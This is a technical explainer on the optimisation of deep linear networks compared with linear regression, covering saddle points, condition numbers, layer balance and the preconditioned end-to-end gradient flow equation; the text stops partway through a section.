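# Why deep linear networks can train worse than linear regression

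## Linear regression rewritten as a product of matrices

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. An ordinary neural network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of adjustable weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. Without the nonlinear functions, the network's output for an input vector x is W_L ... W_1 x. The product of these matrices is itself a matrix, so the network computes a linear map, as linear regression does with a single matrix.

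The two models train differently, though both usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For linear regression, a few lines of algebra are enough to work out how gradient descent behaves. On a product of matrices, it can stall for a long time, depends heavily on the starting weights and the step size, and sometimes finishes at a different linear map. The extra matrices do speed up training for some losses and data sets.

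People rarely train deep linear networks for their predictions. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) gives the usual reason for studying them, which is that their training is still hard to understand and reveals principles that govern training more widely. Adding a layer to an ordinary network changes both the set of functions it can compute and the path that training takes through them. Without the nonlinearity, the set of functions stays fixed and a formula gives the best achievable loss, so any shortfall must come from the training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) add in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these models keep many hallmarks of realistic networks, including sharp transitions during training and a strong dependence on the starting weights. How far a particular result carries over to nonlinear networks has to be tested case by case.

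### Gradient descent on a single matrix

The task in linear regression is to find, from n examples that pair an input vector x_i with a target vector y_i, the matrix W that minimises the squared loss

ℓ(W) = (1/2n) × the sum over i of ‖W x_i − y_i‖².

Write C for the average of x_i x_i^T, which is the covariance of the inputs when they have mean zero, and M for a matrix that achieves the lowest loss (the least-squares solution). The gradient of the loss, the matrix of its slopes with respect to each entry of W, then takes a compact form:

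G = (W − M) C.

Gradient descent with step size η replaces W by W − ηG. Subtracting M from both sides shows what happens to the error W − M: each step multiplies it on the right by (I − ηC), where I is the identity matrix. Now take an eigenvector v of C, a direction that C only stretches, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Here λ is the variance of the inputs along v, and it is also the curvature of the loss in the corresponding direction. Along v, every step multiplies the error by

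1 − ηλ,

and the error in one eigendirection has no influence on the error in another.

Grosse works out the consequences in *A Toy Model*, a lecture chapter on regression. The error along v shrinks only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2, so the step size must stay below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The same step size applies to the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, and late in training the error along that direction accounts for nearly all the remaining loss. The number of steps needed to reach a small loss ε grows in proportion to κ log(1/ε), where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number.

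Suppose the inputs vary in two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so κ = 100. With step size η = 1, the error in the first direction vanishes in one step, but the error in the second is multiplied by 0.99 at each step and takes about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold. The best constant step size, about 1.98, reduces this to about 230 steps. Ratios this large arise easily, since recording a length in kilometres instead of metres divides its variance by a million.

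The remedy is to whiten the data by rescaling and rotating the inputs until C is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue is then 1, so κ is 1, and a single step with η = 1 reduces the error to zero. Regression on whitened data is therefore a demanding baseline, because no other method can converge in fewer steps. Grosse warns that whitening may harm predictions on new data. Low-variance directions often carry mostly noise, and whitening makes gradient descent fit them as fast as the others.

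If some eigenvalue is zero, as happens whenever there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the factor 1 − ηλ equals 1 and the corresponding part of W never changes. Many matrices then share the lowest loss, and gradient descent converges to the one closest to its starting point. If W starts at zero, this is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries.

A critical point of a function is a point where its gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower value, a global minimum if no point does, and a saddle point if the function falls in some directions and rises in others. The regression loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Every critical point of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent on the regression loss can only converge to a global minimum.

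### Several matrices in place of one

Now replace W by a product:

W = W_L W_{L−1} ... W_1.

The depth L is the number of weight matrices, so L = 1 is linear regression. Some papers count layers of units instead, so their depths differ. The product W is the end-to-end map. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) states that the set of possible maps stays the same exactly when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. With that width, one matrix can apply W while the others pass their inputs along unchanged. A narrower layer limits the rank of the product and so excludes some maps.

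The standard problem of recognising handwritten digits has 784 inputs and 10 outputs. For a task of this size, a deep linear network can represent every linear map if its hidden layers have a width of at least 10. Linear regression has 7,840 weights on this task, while a network with L = 3 and hidden layers of width 100 has 89,400 and can represent the same maps.

Each layer's gradient follows from a short calculation. Nudge one matrix W_j by a small amount D and leave the others alone. The end-to-end map then changes by A D B, where A = W_L ... W_{j+1} is the product of the layers above and B = W_{j−1} ... W_1 the product of those below. The loss responds to a change in the end-to-end map through the regression gradient G, and moving A and B to the other side of the inner product gives

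gradient for W_j = A^T G B^T.

So the gradient for each layer is the regression gradient multiplied by all the other layers. Small layers shrink it and large ones magnify it. If the other layers are all zero, the layer's gradient is zero, however wrong the current map is.

Cohen and Razin use this to prove in two lines that the loss is no longer convex in the weights. When every matrix is zero and L ≥ 2, each layer's gradient contains a zero factor, so the origin is a critical point. If the loss were convex, the origin would be a global minimum, but it is not unless the zero map is the best fit.

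*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) also shows that when there are enough data to make the regression solution unique, the factored problem still has infinitely many solutions, with others arbitrarily close to each one. Inserting an invertible matrix P and its inverse between two layers turns one solution into another, since (W_2 P^{-1})(P W_1) = W_2 W_1. These solutions all compute the same map, but they have different weights, and the gradients around them differ.

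### The scalar chain and gradient flow

Most of these effects already appear with one number per layer. The scalar chain has weights a_1, ..., a_L, a target number s, and the loss

1/2 (s − a_1 a_2 ... a_L)².

If u is the product of the weights, the gradient with respect to a_j is −(s − u) times the product of all the other weights. This is the layer formula with numbers in place of matrices.

If a chain has L = 3 weights, all equal to 0.1, and the target is s = 1, the product of the weights is u = 0.001. A regression model whose single weight is 0.001 has a gradient of size 0.999. Each weight in the chain has a gradient of size 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.1, about a hundredth as large. One gradient step with learning rate 0.1 takes u to 0.101 in the regression and to 0.00103 in the chain. The multiplication can also help by making the gradients larger. With s = 10 and all three weights at 2, the product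 is 8, the regression gradient has size 2, and each weight in the chain has a gradient of size 8.

For the chain with L = 2 and s = 1, the loss is 0.5 at the origin, 0.490 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.510 at (0.1, −0.1), so the origin is a saddle point. The loss is not convex, because it is zero at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but positive at the origin, halfway between them. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) used the same example in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*. They measured the loss along straight lines between the starting and trained weights of seven much larger models, and argued that this two-weight model reproduces the main features of what they saw, including the flat stretch near the origin.

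Discrete steps are awkward to analyse on such a surface, so theorists mostly work with gradient flow. This is gradient descent in the limit of vanishingly small steps, written as a differential equation in which each weight moves at a speed equal to minus its gradient. For the chain,

da_j/dt = (s − u) × (the product of the other weights),

and time t corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. At L = 1 the product of the other weights is 1, and the solution is u(t) = s − (s − u(0)) e^{−t}, a plain exponential approach. The same holds for whole matrices. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, show that when the inputs have equal variance in all directions, regression under gradient flow moves W along the straight line from its starting point to the least-squares solution. Gradient flow has one blind spot, which is that it cannot diverge from too large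 a step, so any penalty that depth imposes on the usable step size is invisible in it.

The chain is useful to study because, under certain conditions, a full network splits into a set of such chains. The split uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by a non-negative number s (the singular value), and outputs the result along a direction p. The directions v are perpendicular to one another, as are the directions p. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1.

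Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, used the singular value decomposition to split the least-squares map on whitened data into modes that the network has to learn. If the output directions of each layer's starting matrix are the input directions of the next, the modes never interact. Each mode's strength u is then a product of one number per layer, and it grows towards the mode's singular value s exactly as in the scalar chain. Random starting weights do not line up this way, so the modes compete for the hidden units. Saxe and colleagues still found that the aligned solution for L = 2 approximated runs from small random weights reasonably well on a task with 32 orthogonal input patterns.

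### What it means to optimise worse

A deeper network may need more steps to reach the same loss. In the scalar experiment of *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026), chains of every depth reached the same target. The single weight got there by steady geometric decay, while the deeper chains, starting from small weights, stayed on a long plateau and then jumped. Such comparisons depend on which steps are counted. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, subtract the time the weights take to leave the neighbourhood of zero, and on some hard regression tasks the deeper network's loss then falls at a faster rate. If every step were counted, the deeper network could be slower on the same run.

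The data also affect training, as they do in linear regression. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* also reports on a deep linear network of width 512, trained for 12,000 steps to solve a discretised differential equation. Its error fell to machine precision when the input variance was equal in all 128 directions, but levelled off at 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ when the variance dropped steeply from one direction to the next.

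Training may also get stuck. With L ≥ 2, weights that start at exactly zero stay there forever, whereas linear regression trains normally from zero. Under squared loss, Goodfellow and colleagues point out, every minimum of a deep linear network is global, so the places to get stuck are saddle points. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) identifies these as a drawback of the added layers, at least in theory. Some saddles have a direction of negative curvature that leads away from them, and others are flat to second order. Near the flat ones, according to Wendin and Altafini, progress can become so slow that training ends prematurely. On the loss curve, this would look the same as convergence.

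Finally, training the product may end at a different linear map than linear regression does. Both reach the same map if the least-squares solution is unique, the layers are wide enough and training reaches the lowest loss. With too few data, many maps fit equally well. Linear regression started at zero finds the one with the smallest norm, but Cohen and Razin note that for the product it is unclear in advance which one gradient descent will find. The product's map may predict new data better or worse, even though the training loss is the same.

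Training runs with different values of L can give different results if stopped early, even when they would end at the same solution. Gusev and colleagues trained linear classifiers with L = 1, 2 and 3 on handwritten digits, starting from small weights. At L = 2 and L = 3, accuracy rose, dropped sharply and recovered only much later, while at L = 1 there was no such drop. They also proved that, for inputs with equal variance in all directions, the training accuracy of regression (L = 1) under gradient flow never decreases if the least-squares map classifies every training example correctly.

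## The saddle points that extra layers create

The data and the layer widths determine a network's loss surface, which gives the loss at every setting of the weights. The starting weights and the step size only affect the path training takes across this surface. The surface for linear regression has no saddle points. Multiplying weight matrices together creates them, and with three or more layers, some are flat to second order.

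### Every local minimum is global

With squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is a global minimum. Baldi and Hornik proved this in 1989 for L = 2, with a hidden layer narrower than the input and the output, and conjectured that it holds at any depth. Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) for any L ≥ 2 and any layer widths, and showed that every other critical point is a saddle point.

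Kawaguchi's proof assumes that the inputs vary in every direction, that the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets has full rank, and that there are no more outputs than inputs. It also assumes that the covariance matrix of the regression's predictions has distinct eigenvalues, which on whitened data means that no two modes share a singular value.

Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, dropped the last two conditions and found a simpler proof. They compare the network with a linear regression whose matrix has rank at most the width of the narrowest layer. If all layers but one stay fixed, the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem in the remaining layer. At a local minimum, that layer can therefore be replaced with a nearby full-rank least-squares solution without changing the loss. Repeating this for other layers brings the end-to-end map to the highest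 rank the widths permit. From there, small changes to the layers can produce any small change to the map that respects the rank limit. The map must therefore be a local minimum of the rank-limited regression, and Lu and Kawaguchi show that every such minimum is global.

Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, removed the remaining assumptions about the data and extended the argument to other losses. For any convex differentiable loss, a deep linear network has a bad local minimum only if the network with L = 2 and the same narrowest width has one. With squared loss, a deep linear network never has one. Wendin and Altafini note that with other losses, a hidden layer narrower than both the input and the output can create bad local minima.

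In the scalar chain, suppose that every gradient is zero but the product u differs from the target s. By the chain's gradient formula, every product of L − 1 weights must then be zero, so at least two of the weights are zero. Moving each zero weight slightly up or down changes u from 0 to a small positive or negative number, depending on the signs chosen. Changing u towards s lowers the loss and changing it away from s raises the loss, so the point is a saddle.

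The theorem covers only the plain loss. The penalty that many practitioners add on the size of the weights can create bad local minima. Suppose we add 0.05 × (a_1² + a_2² + a_3²) to the loss of the chain with L = 3 and s = 1. Near the origin, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the original loss falls at most with its cube, so the origin becomes a local minimum with loss 0.5. At (1, 1, 1) the loss is only 0.15. For L ≥ 3, any positive penalty makes the origin a local minimum. For L = 2, the origin remains a saddle if the penalty is weak enough. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) classifies all the critical points of a regularised problem of this kind and constructs a non-global local minimum at L = 4.

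Even without a penalty, the absence of bad minima puts no limit on training time. Wendin and Altafini write out how fast the chain's loss falls under gradient flow:

dℓ/dt = −2Kℓ,

where K is the sum, over the layers, of the squared product of all the other weights. At L = 1 there are no other weights, K is 1, and the loss falls at the same relative rate throughout training. With L = 2 and both weights at 0.1, K is 0.02. With L = 3 and all weights at 0.1, K is 0.0003, so the loss falls more than 3,000 times as slowly as in the regression. Nothing in the theorem keeps K away from zero.

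### The origin at each depth

The clearest example of a saddle is the origin, where every weight is zero. Multiplying out the chain's loss gives

1/2 s² − s (a_1 a_2 ... a_L) + 1/2 (a_1 a_2 ... a_L)².

Close to the origin the middle term decides the shape of the surface, and its degree is L.

At L = 1, the leading non-constant term of the loss near the origin is −s a_1. The gradient at the origin is therefore −s, so the origin is not a critical point unless the target s is zero.

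At L = 2 the slope is zero and the middle term is −s a_1 a_2. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has zeros on its diagonal and −s off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface along them. For positive s, the surface curves down along (1, 1), where the two weights grow together, with curvature −s. It curves up along (1, −1), where they take opposite signs, with curvature +s.

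At L = 3 the middle term is −s a_1 a_2 a_3. Every second derivative of this term is zero at the origin, so the Hessian is the zero matrix. The loss still falls if all three weights increase together from the origin, but only in proportion to the cube of the distance, and it rises if all three decrease together.

With s = 1, the loss at the origin is 0.5 at every depth L. Moving all the weights from 0 to 0.1 lowers it to 0.405 at L = 1, 0.490 at L = 2, 0.499 at L = 3 and only 0.49999 at L = 5.

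A strict saddle point has a Hessian with at least one negative eigenvalue. At a non-strict saddle the Hessian has none, and only third or higher derivatives reveal the directions in which the loss falls. The origin is thus a strict saddle at L = 2 and a non-strict one at every L ≥ 3. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) defines a saddle's order as one less than the order of the first derivative that reveals such a direction. The origin therefore has order L − 1 and becomes flatter with every added layer.

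The same holds for whole matrices. For L = 2, Innocenti and colleagues write the Hessian at the origin in terms of the average of x_i y_i^T, which measures how inputs and targets vary together. The Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of that matrix, each repeated once for every hidden unit. On whitened data, those singular values are the singular values of the modes, so the loss curves down most sharply along the strongest mode. For L ≥ 3, the whole Hessian at the origin is zero for any data.

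Cohen and Razin show that this does not depend on squared loss. With three or more layers, the origin is a non-strict saddle for any differentiable loss that the zero map does not minimise locally. Convergence theorems that require every saddle to be strict therefore do not apply to these networks.

Near a strict saddle, an algorithm can detect negative curvature. In the chain with L = 2 and s = 1, the curvature along (1, 1) is close to −1 anywhere near the origin. With L = 3, the saddle is non-strict, and the curvature along (1, 1, 1) shrinks from about −0.2 when the weights are 0.1 to about −0.02 when they are 0.01. At the non-strict saddle itself, the gradient is zero and no direction curves downwards, which is also true of a local minimum. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks*, point out that an algorithm therefore needs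 at least third derivatives to tell the two apart. Gradient descent from random starting weights almost never ends at a strict saddle, but *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that it can take exponential time to get past a series of them.

### Which saddles are strict

The origin is one of infinitely many saddles. In the chain with L = 3, every point with at least two zero weights is a saddle, so the saddles make up the three coordinate axes. At the point (c, 0, 0) the curvatures are +sc, −sc and 0, so the saddle is strict unless c is zero. The origin is therefore the only non-strict saddle. With L = 4, every point with at least three zero weights is a non-strict saddle, so there are infinitely many non-strict saddles.

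Kawaguchi proved in general that every saddle of the squared loss is strict with one hidden layer, and that non-strict saddles always exist with two or more. A saddle can be non-strict only if the product of the middle layers, W_{L−1} ... W_2, has rank below the width of the narrowest hidden layer. Kawaguchi's conditions on the targets, which include full rank, exclude some ordinary problems. For example, targets generated by a linear network whose hidden layer is narrower than its output cannot have full rank. For one hidden layer, Zhu and colleagues proved the same result assuming only that the inputs vary in every direction.

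Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, worked out exactly which saddles are strict, under the same assumptions as Kawaguchi. They start from the map that the network computes at a critical point, which on whitened data contains some of the modes at full strength and none of the others. Its loss exceeds the best achievable loss by half the sum of the squared singular values of the missing modes. With d_y outputs, and hidden layers at least that wide, there are 2^{d_y} possible subsets of modes, so the critical points have at most 2^{d_y} different loss values.

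For example, suppose that there are three modes with singular values 3, 2 and 1, and that the layers are wide enough for all of them. With L ≥ 3, the eight heights are:

| Singular values of the modes in the map | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | strict and non-strict saddles |
| 1 | 6.5 | strict saddles |
| 2 | 5 | strict saddles |
| 2 and 1 | 4.5 | strict saddles |
| 3 | 2.5 | strict and non-strict saddles |
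| 3 and 1 | 2 | strict saddles |
| 3 and 2 | 0.5 | strict and non-strict saddles |
| 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | global minima |

If the map contains a weaker mode while a stronger one is missing, the saddle is always strict. The network can lower the loss at second order by rotating the weaker mode towards the stronger one. Wendin and Altafini show that the curvature along this rotation is negative, with a size set by the difference between the two squared singular values.

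At the other saddles, the map contains exactly the r strongest modes. This is the best map of rank r, so the loss can fall only if the map gains another mode. At least two layers have to change together for this to happen, because the loss is convex in each layer separately and a critical point already minimises it with respect to each one.

Achour and colleagues therefore examine each pair of layers, W_i and W_j with i > j. A new mode needs a route through the layers between them,

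W_{i−1} ... W_{j+1},

and a route from the input to layer j and from layer i to the output. They describe this outer route with a single product, in which Σ_XY, the sum of x_i y_i^T over the data, links the two ends of the network:

W_{j−1} ... W_1 Σ_XY W_L ... W_{i+1}.

Both products have rank at least r, because the r modes already in the map pass through them. If either has rank exactly r, it cannot carry another mode, so changing W_i and W_j cannot lower the loss at second order. Achour and colleagues call such a pair of layers tightened. The saddle is non-strict exactly when every pair of layers is tightened.

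Under this rule, every saddle is strict when L = 2. There is only one pair of layers, with none between them, and the outer product is Σ_XY itself, so both routes have rank above r. When L ≥ 3, a critical point of this kind is non-strict whenever three of its layers have rank exactly r, as they do at the origin, where r = 0. Both strict and non-strict saddles then exist for every r below the highest rank that the layers allow.

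The non-strict saddles therefore occur at only a few loss values, which in the example are 7, 2.5 and 0.5. These are the lowest losses that linear regression could reach with a matrix of rank 0, 1 and 2, respectively. A run that stalls near one of these saddles has a map that fits the data about as well as any map of its rank.

### Training from beside a saddle

Achour and colleagues also tested how much the type of saddle matters. They trained networks with L = 5, ten inputs, four outputs and hidden layers of width 10 on 100 examples, whose inputs and targets were independent random numbers. Each run began near a saddle whose map contained the two strongest modes. In half of the runs the saddle was strict, because the three middle matrices were identity matrices and could carry further modes. In the other half it was non-strict, because the middle matrices set the eight unused directions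 to zero. The network computes the same map at both saddles, so the loss is the same.

The starting weights were not especially close to the saddle. Achour and colleagues added random noise to each layer, about 10% of that layer's norm in size. They then trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. They measured the escape epoch, the first pass through the data after which the loss had fallen more than halfway from the two-mode plateau to the three-mode one. They ran 10,000 trials for each type of saddle and compared the two distributions of escape epochs.

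Adam left the strict saddles quickly but often took many epochs to escape the non-strict ones, where the loss stayed on a plateau that Achour and colleagues say is easy to mistake for a global minimum. This happened even though Adam takes relatively larger steps where gradients have been small, which should help it cross flat regions. Both groups of runs began with nearly the same overall linear map, so the difference must come from how that map is factored across the layers. Linear regression has only one matrix, so this difference cannot arise there.

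The runs deliberately began beside a saddle, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training reaches one. Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, because at a non-strict saddle every pair of layers must meet an exact condition on rank. Training from some starting weights avoids them altogether. Du and Hu proved in 2019 that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss in sufficiently wide networks with Xavier initialisation, which draws random weights with a variance matched to the layer widths. In their proof, the product W_L ... W_2 keeps full rank at every step, with high probability. Achour and colleagues point out that, by their classification, a run that keeps this product at full rank never lands on a non-strict saddle.

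Small starting weights tend to have the opposite effect. Wendin and Altafini explain that the parts of the layers that carry no mode stay close to zero while gradient flow learns the strongest mode. The weights then pass close to a non-strict saddle with one mode, cross a plateau until the second mode grows, and approach another non-strict saddle with two modes. This is typical, but Wendin and Altafini also describe special starting weights from which gradient flow does not learn the modes in order of strength.

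## Layer balance and the equation the whole product obeys

Each layer of a deep linear network has its own gradient under gradient flow, but the layers cannot change independently because a certain difference between each pair of neighbouring layers keeps its starting value throughout training. When that difference is zero, the end-to-end map W follows the gradient flow of linear regression with one added factor, and the individual layers no longer appear in the equation.

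### A difference that stays constant

In the scalar chain, each weight moves at a speed of (s − u) times the product of the other weights. Multiplying this speed by the weight itself completes the product:

a_j × da_j/dt = (s − u) u.

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, and the left-hand side is half the rate of change of a_j². All the squared weights therefore change at the same rate, and a_i² − a_j² stays constant for every pair of layers. For example, if two weights start at 0.1 and 0.2, their squares differ by 0.03. When their product reaches a target of 1, the squares still differ by 0.03, so the weights are about 0.993 and 1.008.

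The same steps work for matrices. Under gradient flow, layer j moves according to

dW_j/dt = −W_{j+1}^T ... W_L^T G W_1^T ... W_{j−1}^T,

where G is the regression gradient. Multiply this equation on the right by W_j^T, and multiply the equation for layer j+1 on the left by W_{j+1}^T. Both right-hand sides become the same product, so

W_{j+1}^T (dW_{j+1}/dt) = (dW_j/dt) W_j^T.

Adding to each side its own transpose gives the rate of change of W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} on the left and of W_j W_j^T on the right. The difference

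W_{j+1}^T W_{j+1} − W_j W_j^T

is therefore constant. The argument uses no property of G, so it holds for any differentiable loss and any data, even if the training examples change from one moment to the next.

The imbalance between two layers is a matrix with one row and one column for each hidden unit between them. The diagonal entry for a unit is the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights. Since the matrix is symmetric, a hidden layer of d units gives up to d(d + 1)/2 constants. Wendin and Altafini simulate a network with L = 5 that has 198 weights and 84 such constants.

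The constants help determine where training ends. In the chain with L = 2, the two weights move along the hyperbola a_2² − a_1² = c until they meet the curve a_1 a_2 = s. Every point on that curve is a solution, so the one that training reaches depends on the starting weights. If c = 0, the hyperbola becomes two diagonal lines. For positive s, gradient flow on the line a_1 = a_2 leads to a solution, but on the line a_1 = −a_2 it converges to the saddle at the origin.

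### Why small starting weights are nearly balanced

A network is balanced if the imbalance is zero for every pair of neighbouring layers. Random starting weights are almost never exactly balanced, but small ones come close. The imbalance depends on the squares of the weights, so dividing all the starting weights by ten divides the imbalance by a hundred. The imbalance then stays the same while the weights grow to ordinary size. If the two weights in the example start at 0.01 and 0.02, they end within 0.02% of each other.

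Cohen and Razin use this argument to justify assuming exact balance. The assumption fits the later part of training better than the beginning, because the imbalance becomes negligible only once the weights have grown. With starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the imbalance of 0.03 is about as large as the squared weights, 0.01 and 0.04, and shrinking both weights by the same factor leaves these proportions unchanged.

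For matrices, Wendin and Altafini show that if the imbalance is at most δ, corresponding singular values x and y of neighbouring layers differ by at most δ/(x + y), so a mode that grows in one layer grows in all of them. The output directions of one layer also line up with the input directions of the next if the singular values are far enough apart. In their simulations with δ = 0.04, the layers lined up approximately when the target's singular values were 1.5 apart. When the singular values came in pairs only 0.1 apart, the directions within each pair did not line up.

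### From the layers to the whole map

Suppose that the network is exactly balanced, and for simplicity that all the matrices are square. The singular value decomposition of layer j is W_j = U_j S_j V_j^T, where the columns of V_j are its input directions, the columns of U_j are its output directions, and S_j is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Balance then means that

V_{j+1} S_{j+1}² V_{j+1}^T = U_j S_j² U_j^T.

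Both sides decompose the same symmetric matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues. All the layers must therefore have the same singular values, S, and we can choose the input directions of each layer to be the output directions of the one below. In the product of the layers, each V_{j+1}^T then cancels the neighbouring U_j, leaving

W = U_L S^L V_1^T.

In a balanced network with L layers, each singular value σ of W corresponds to a singular value σ^{1/L} in every layer. Any linear map has a balanced factorisation, so assuming balance does not restrict what the network can compute. Balance is also a weaker assumption than the one Saxe and colleagues use for their exact solution, which requires the layers to align with the modes of the data as well as with each other. Under balance alone, the singular directions of W can rotate during training.

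Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used this structure to find how W moves. Write A_j for the product of the layers above layer j and B_j for the product of those below. By the product rule, dW/dt is the sum over j of A_j (dW_j/dt) B_j. Inserting the gradient of each layer gives

dW/dt = −(the sum over j of A_j A_j^T G B_j^T B_j).

In a balanced network, the inner directions cancel in these products too:

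A_j A_j^T = U_L S^{2(L−j)} U_L^T = (W W^T)^{(L−j)/L}

B_j^T B_j = V_1 S^{2(j−1)} V_1^T = (W^T W)^{(j−1)/L}.

A fractional power of a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. Substituting these expressions gives the end-to-end equation:

dW/dt = −(the sum from j = 1 to L of (W W^T)^{(L−j)/L} G (W^T W)^{(j−1)/L}).

For linear regression, the equation is dW/dt = −G. A balanced network therefore follows this gradient after a preconditioner stretches it in some directions and shrinks it in others. The preconditioner depends on the current map and the depth, but not on the hidden layers' widths.

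To see what the preconditioner does, split G into parts that each link one input direction of W to one output direction. The part that links the input direction with singular value σ_r' to the output direction with singular value σ_r is multiplied by

the sum from j = 1 to L of σ_r^{2(L−j)/L} σ_r'^{2(j−1)/L}.

These sums are the eigenvalues of the preconditioner. At L = 1 there is a single term with both exponents zero, so every eigenvalue is 1 and the equation reduces to regression. At L = 2 the eigenvalue is σ_r + σ_r'. If both directions belong to the same singular value σ, it is L σ^{2−2/L} at any depth. For a map with singular values 1 and 0.01, the eigenvalues are:

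| Depth L | Both directions have σ = 1 | One has σ = 1, the other 0.01 | Both have σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.19 | 0.0032 |

With L = 5, the network corrects an error in the strong direction five times as fast as regression does, but it corrects an error of the same size in the weak direction about 300 times more slowly than regression does.

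The preconditioner nearly vanishes when W is small, because the exponents in each term add up to 2 − 2/L, which is positive for every L above 1. If the largest singular value of W is 0.001, no eigenvalue exceeds 0.002 at L = 2 or 0.0003 at L = 3. The value 0.0003 is the factor K that made the loss fall so slowly in the chain with three weights of 0.1. A large W has the opposite effect, and in the chain with three weights of 2 the eigenvalue is 3 × 8^{4/3} = 48.

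Between these extremes, if every layer starts as the identity matrix, the network is balanced and each eigenvalue equals L, so at first it moves exactly as regression would with a step size L times as large.

An eigenvalue is also zero whenever both directions have singular value zero, so a balanced network, unlike linear regression, cannot begin to learn a direction missing from both the inputs and the outputs of its map. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege, 2021) cites a proof that if the layers are balanced, the rank of W stays constant at all finite times, though it may drop in the limit.

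If the directions of W also line up with the modes of whitened data, each mode of strength u and target s follows

du/dt = L u^{2−2/L} (s − u).

At L = 1, this equation gives the exponential convergence of linear regression. At greater depth, the extra factor makes weak modes grow slowly and strong modes grow quickly.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the equation describes ordinary gradient descent, which takes finite steps from weights that are only roughly balanced. On a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor measurements of 128 features each, they compared networks with L = 2 and L = 3 to a single weight vector trained with the corresponding preconditioner. The loss curves nearly coincided for squared loss and for a loss based on the fourth power of the error. Hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 also gave similar curves, as the equation predicts. The test covered small step sizes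 and small starting weights, the conditions under which the derivation should hold.

### The equation for a single output

With one output, W is a row vector with a single non-zero singular value, its length ‖W‖. The term for j = 1 multiplies the whole gradient by ‖W‖^{2−2/L}. Each of the other L − 1 terms has the same factor, but keeps only the part of the gradient that points along W. The end-to-end equation becomes

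dW/dt = −‖W‖^{2−2/L} × (G + (L − 1) × the projection of G onto W).

The effective step size therefore grows with the length of W, and the gradient's component along W counts L times as much as the components perpendicular to it. Arora and colleagues compare the second effect to momentum, an optimisation method that adds a running total of past gradients to each step. Training that starts near zero reaches W by moving in its direction, so the extra weight favours the direction taken so far. The comparison is loose, because momentum keeps moving the weights when the current gradient is zero, whereas under this equation they stop. The extra weight also makes W shrink faster when the gradient step points back towards the origin.

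Some penalty added to the regression loss might seem able to produce the same motion. Arora and colleagues prove that none can when L is at least 3, provided that the regression gradient is continuous near W = 0 and not zero there. Their proof uses the fact that the gradient of any function adds up to zero around a closed loop. The simplest example has a constant gradient G of length 1. Follow the line through the origin along G from distance R on one side to distance r, go round the origin on a half-circle of radius r, continue outwards to R, and return on a half-circle of radius R. The right-hand side of the equation, without its minus sign, adds up to

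2 (R^{3−2/L} − r^{3−2/L}) × (L²/(3L − 2) − 1).

The projection multiplies the contribution of the straight parts by L and adds nothing on the half-circles, which run at right angles to W. The total is zero only for L = 1 and L = 2, so for larger L the motion is not ordinary gradient flow on any function of W. It is still gradient flow on the original loss if the distance between maps is measured in a way that depends on the current map and on L, as *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network* (Lindsey and Menon, 2025) describes.

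### When the layers start out unequal

The near-standstill at small W depends on all the layers being small together. The chain with L = 2 shows what happens otherwise. The product u = a_1 a_2 changes at the rate

du/dt = (a_1² + a_2²)(s − u).

If c is the conserved difference a_2² − a_1², then (a_1² + a_2²)² = c² + 4 a_1² a_2² = c² + 4u², and therefore

du/dt = sqrt(c² + 4u²) (s − u).

If c = 0 and u is positive, the factor in front of (s − u) is 2u, which is tiny at the start. If c is nonzero, the factor never falls below |c|. When |c| is much larger than both u and s, the equation is close to du/dt = |c| (s − u), which is linear regression with its speed multiplied by |c|.

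For s = 1 and a starting product of u = 0.001, integrating the equation gives these times for u to reach 0.5:

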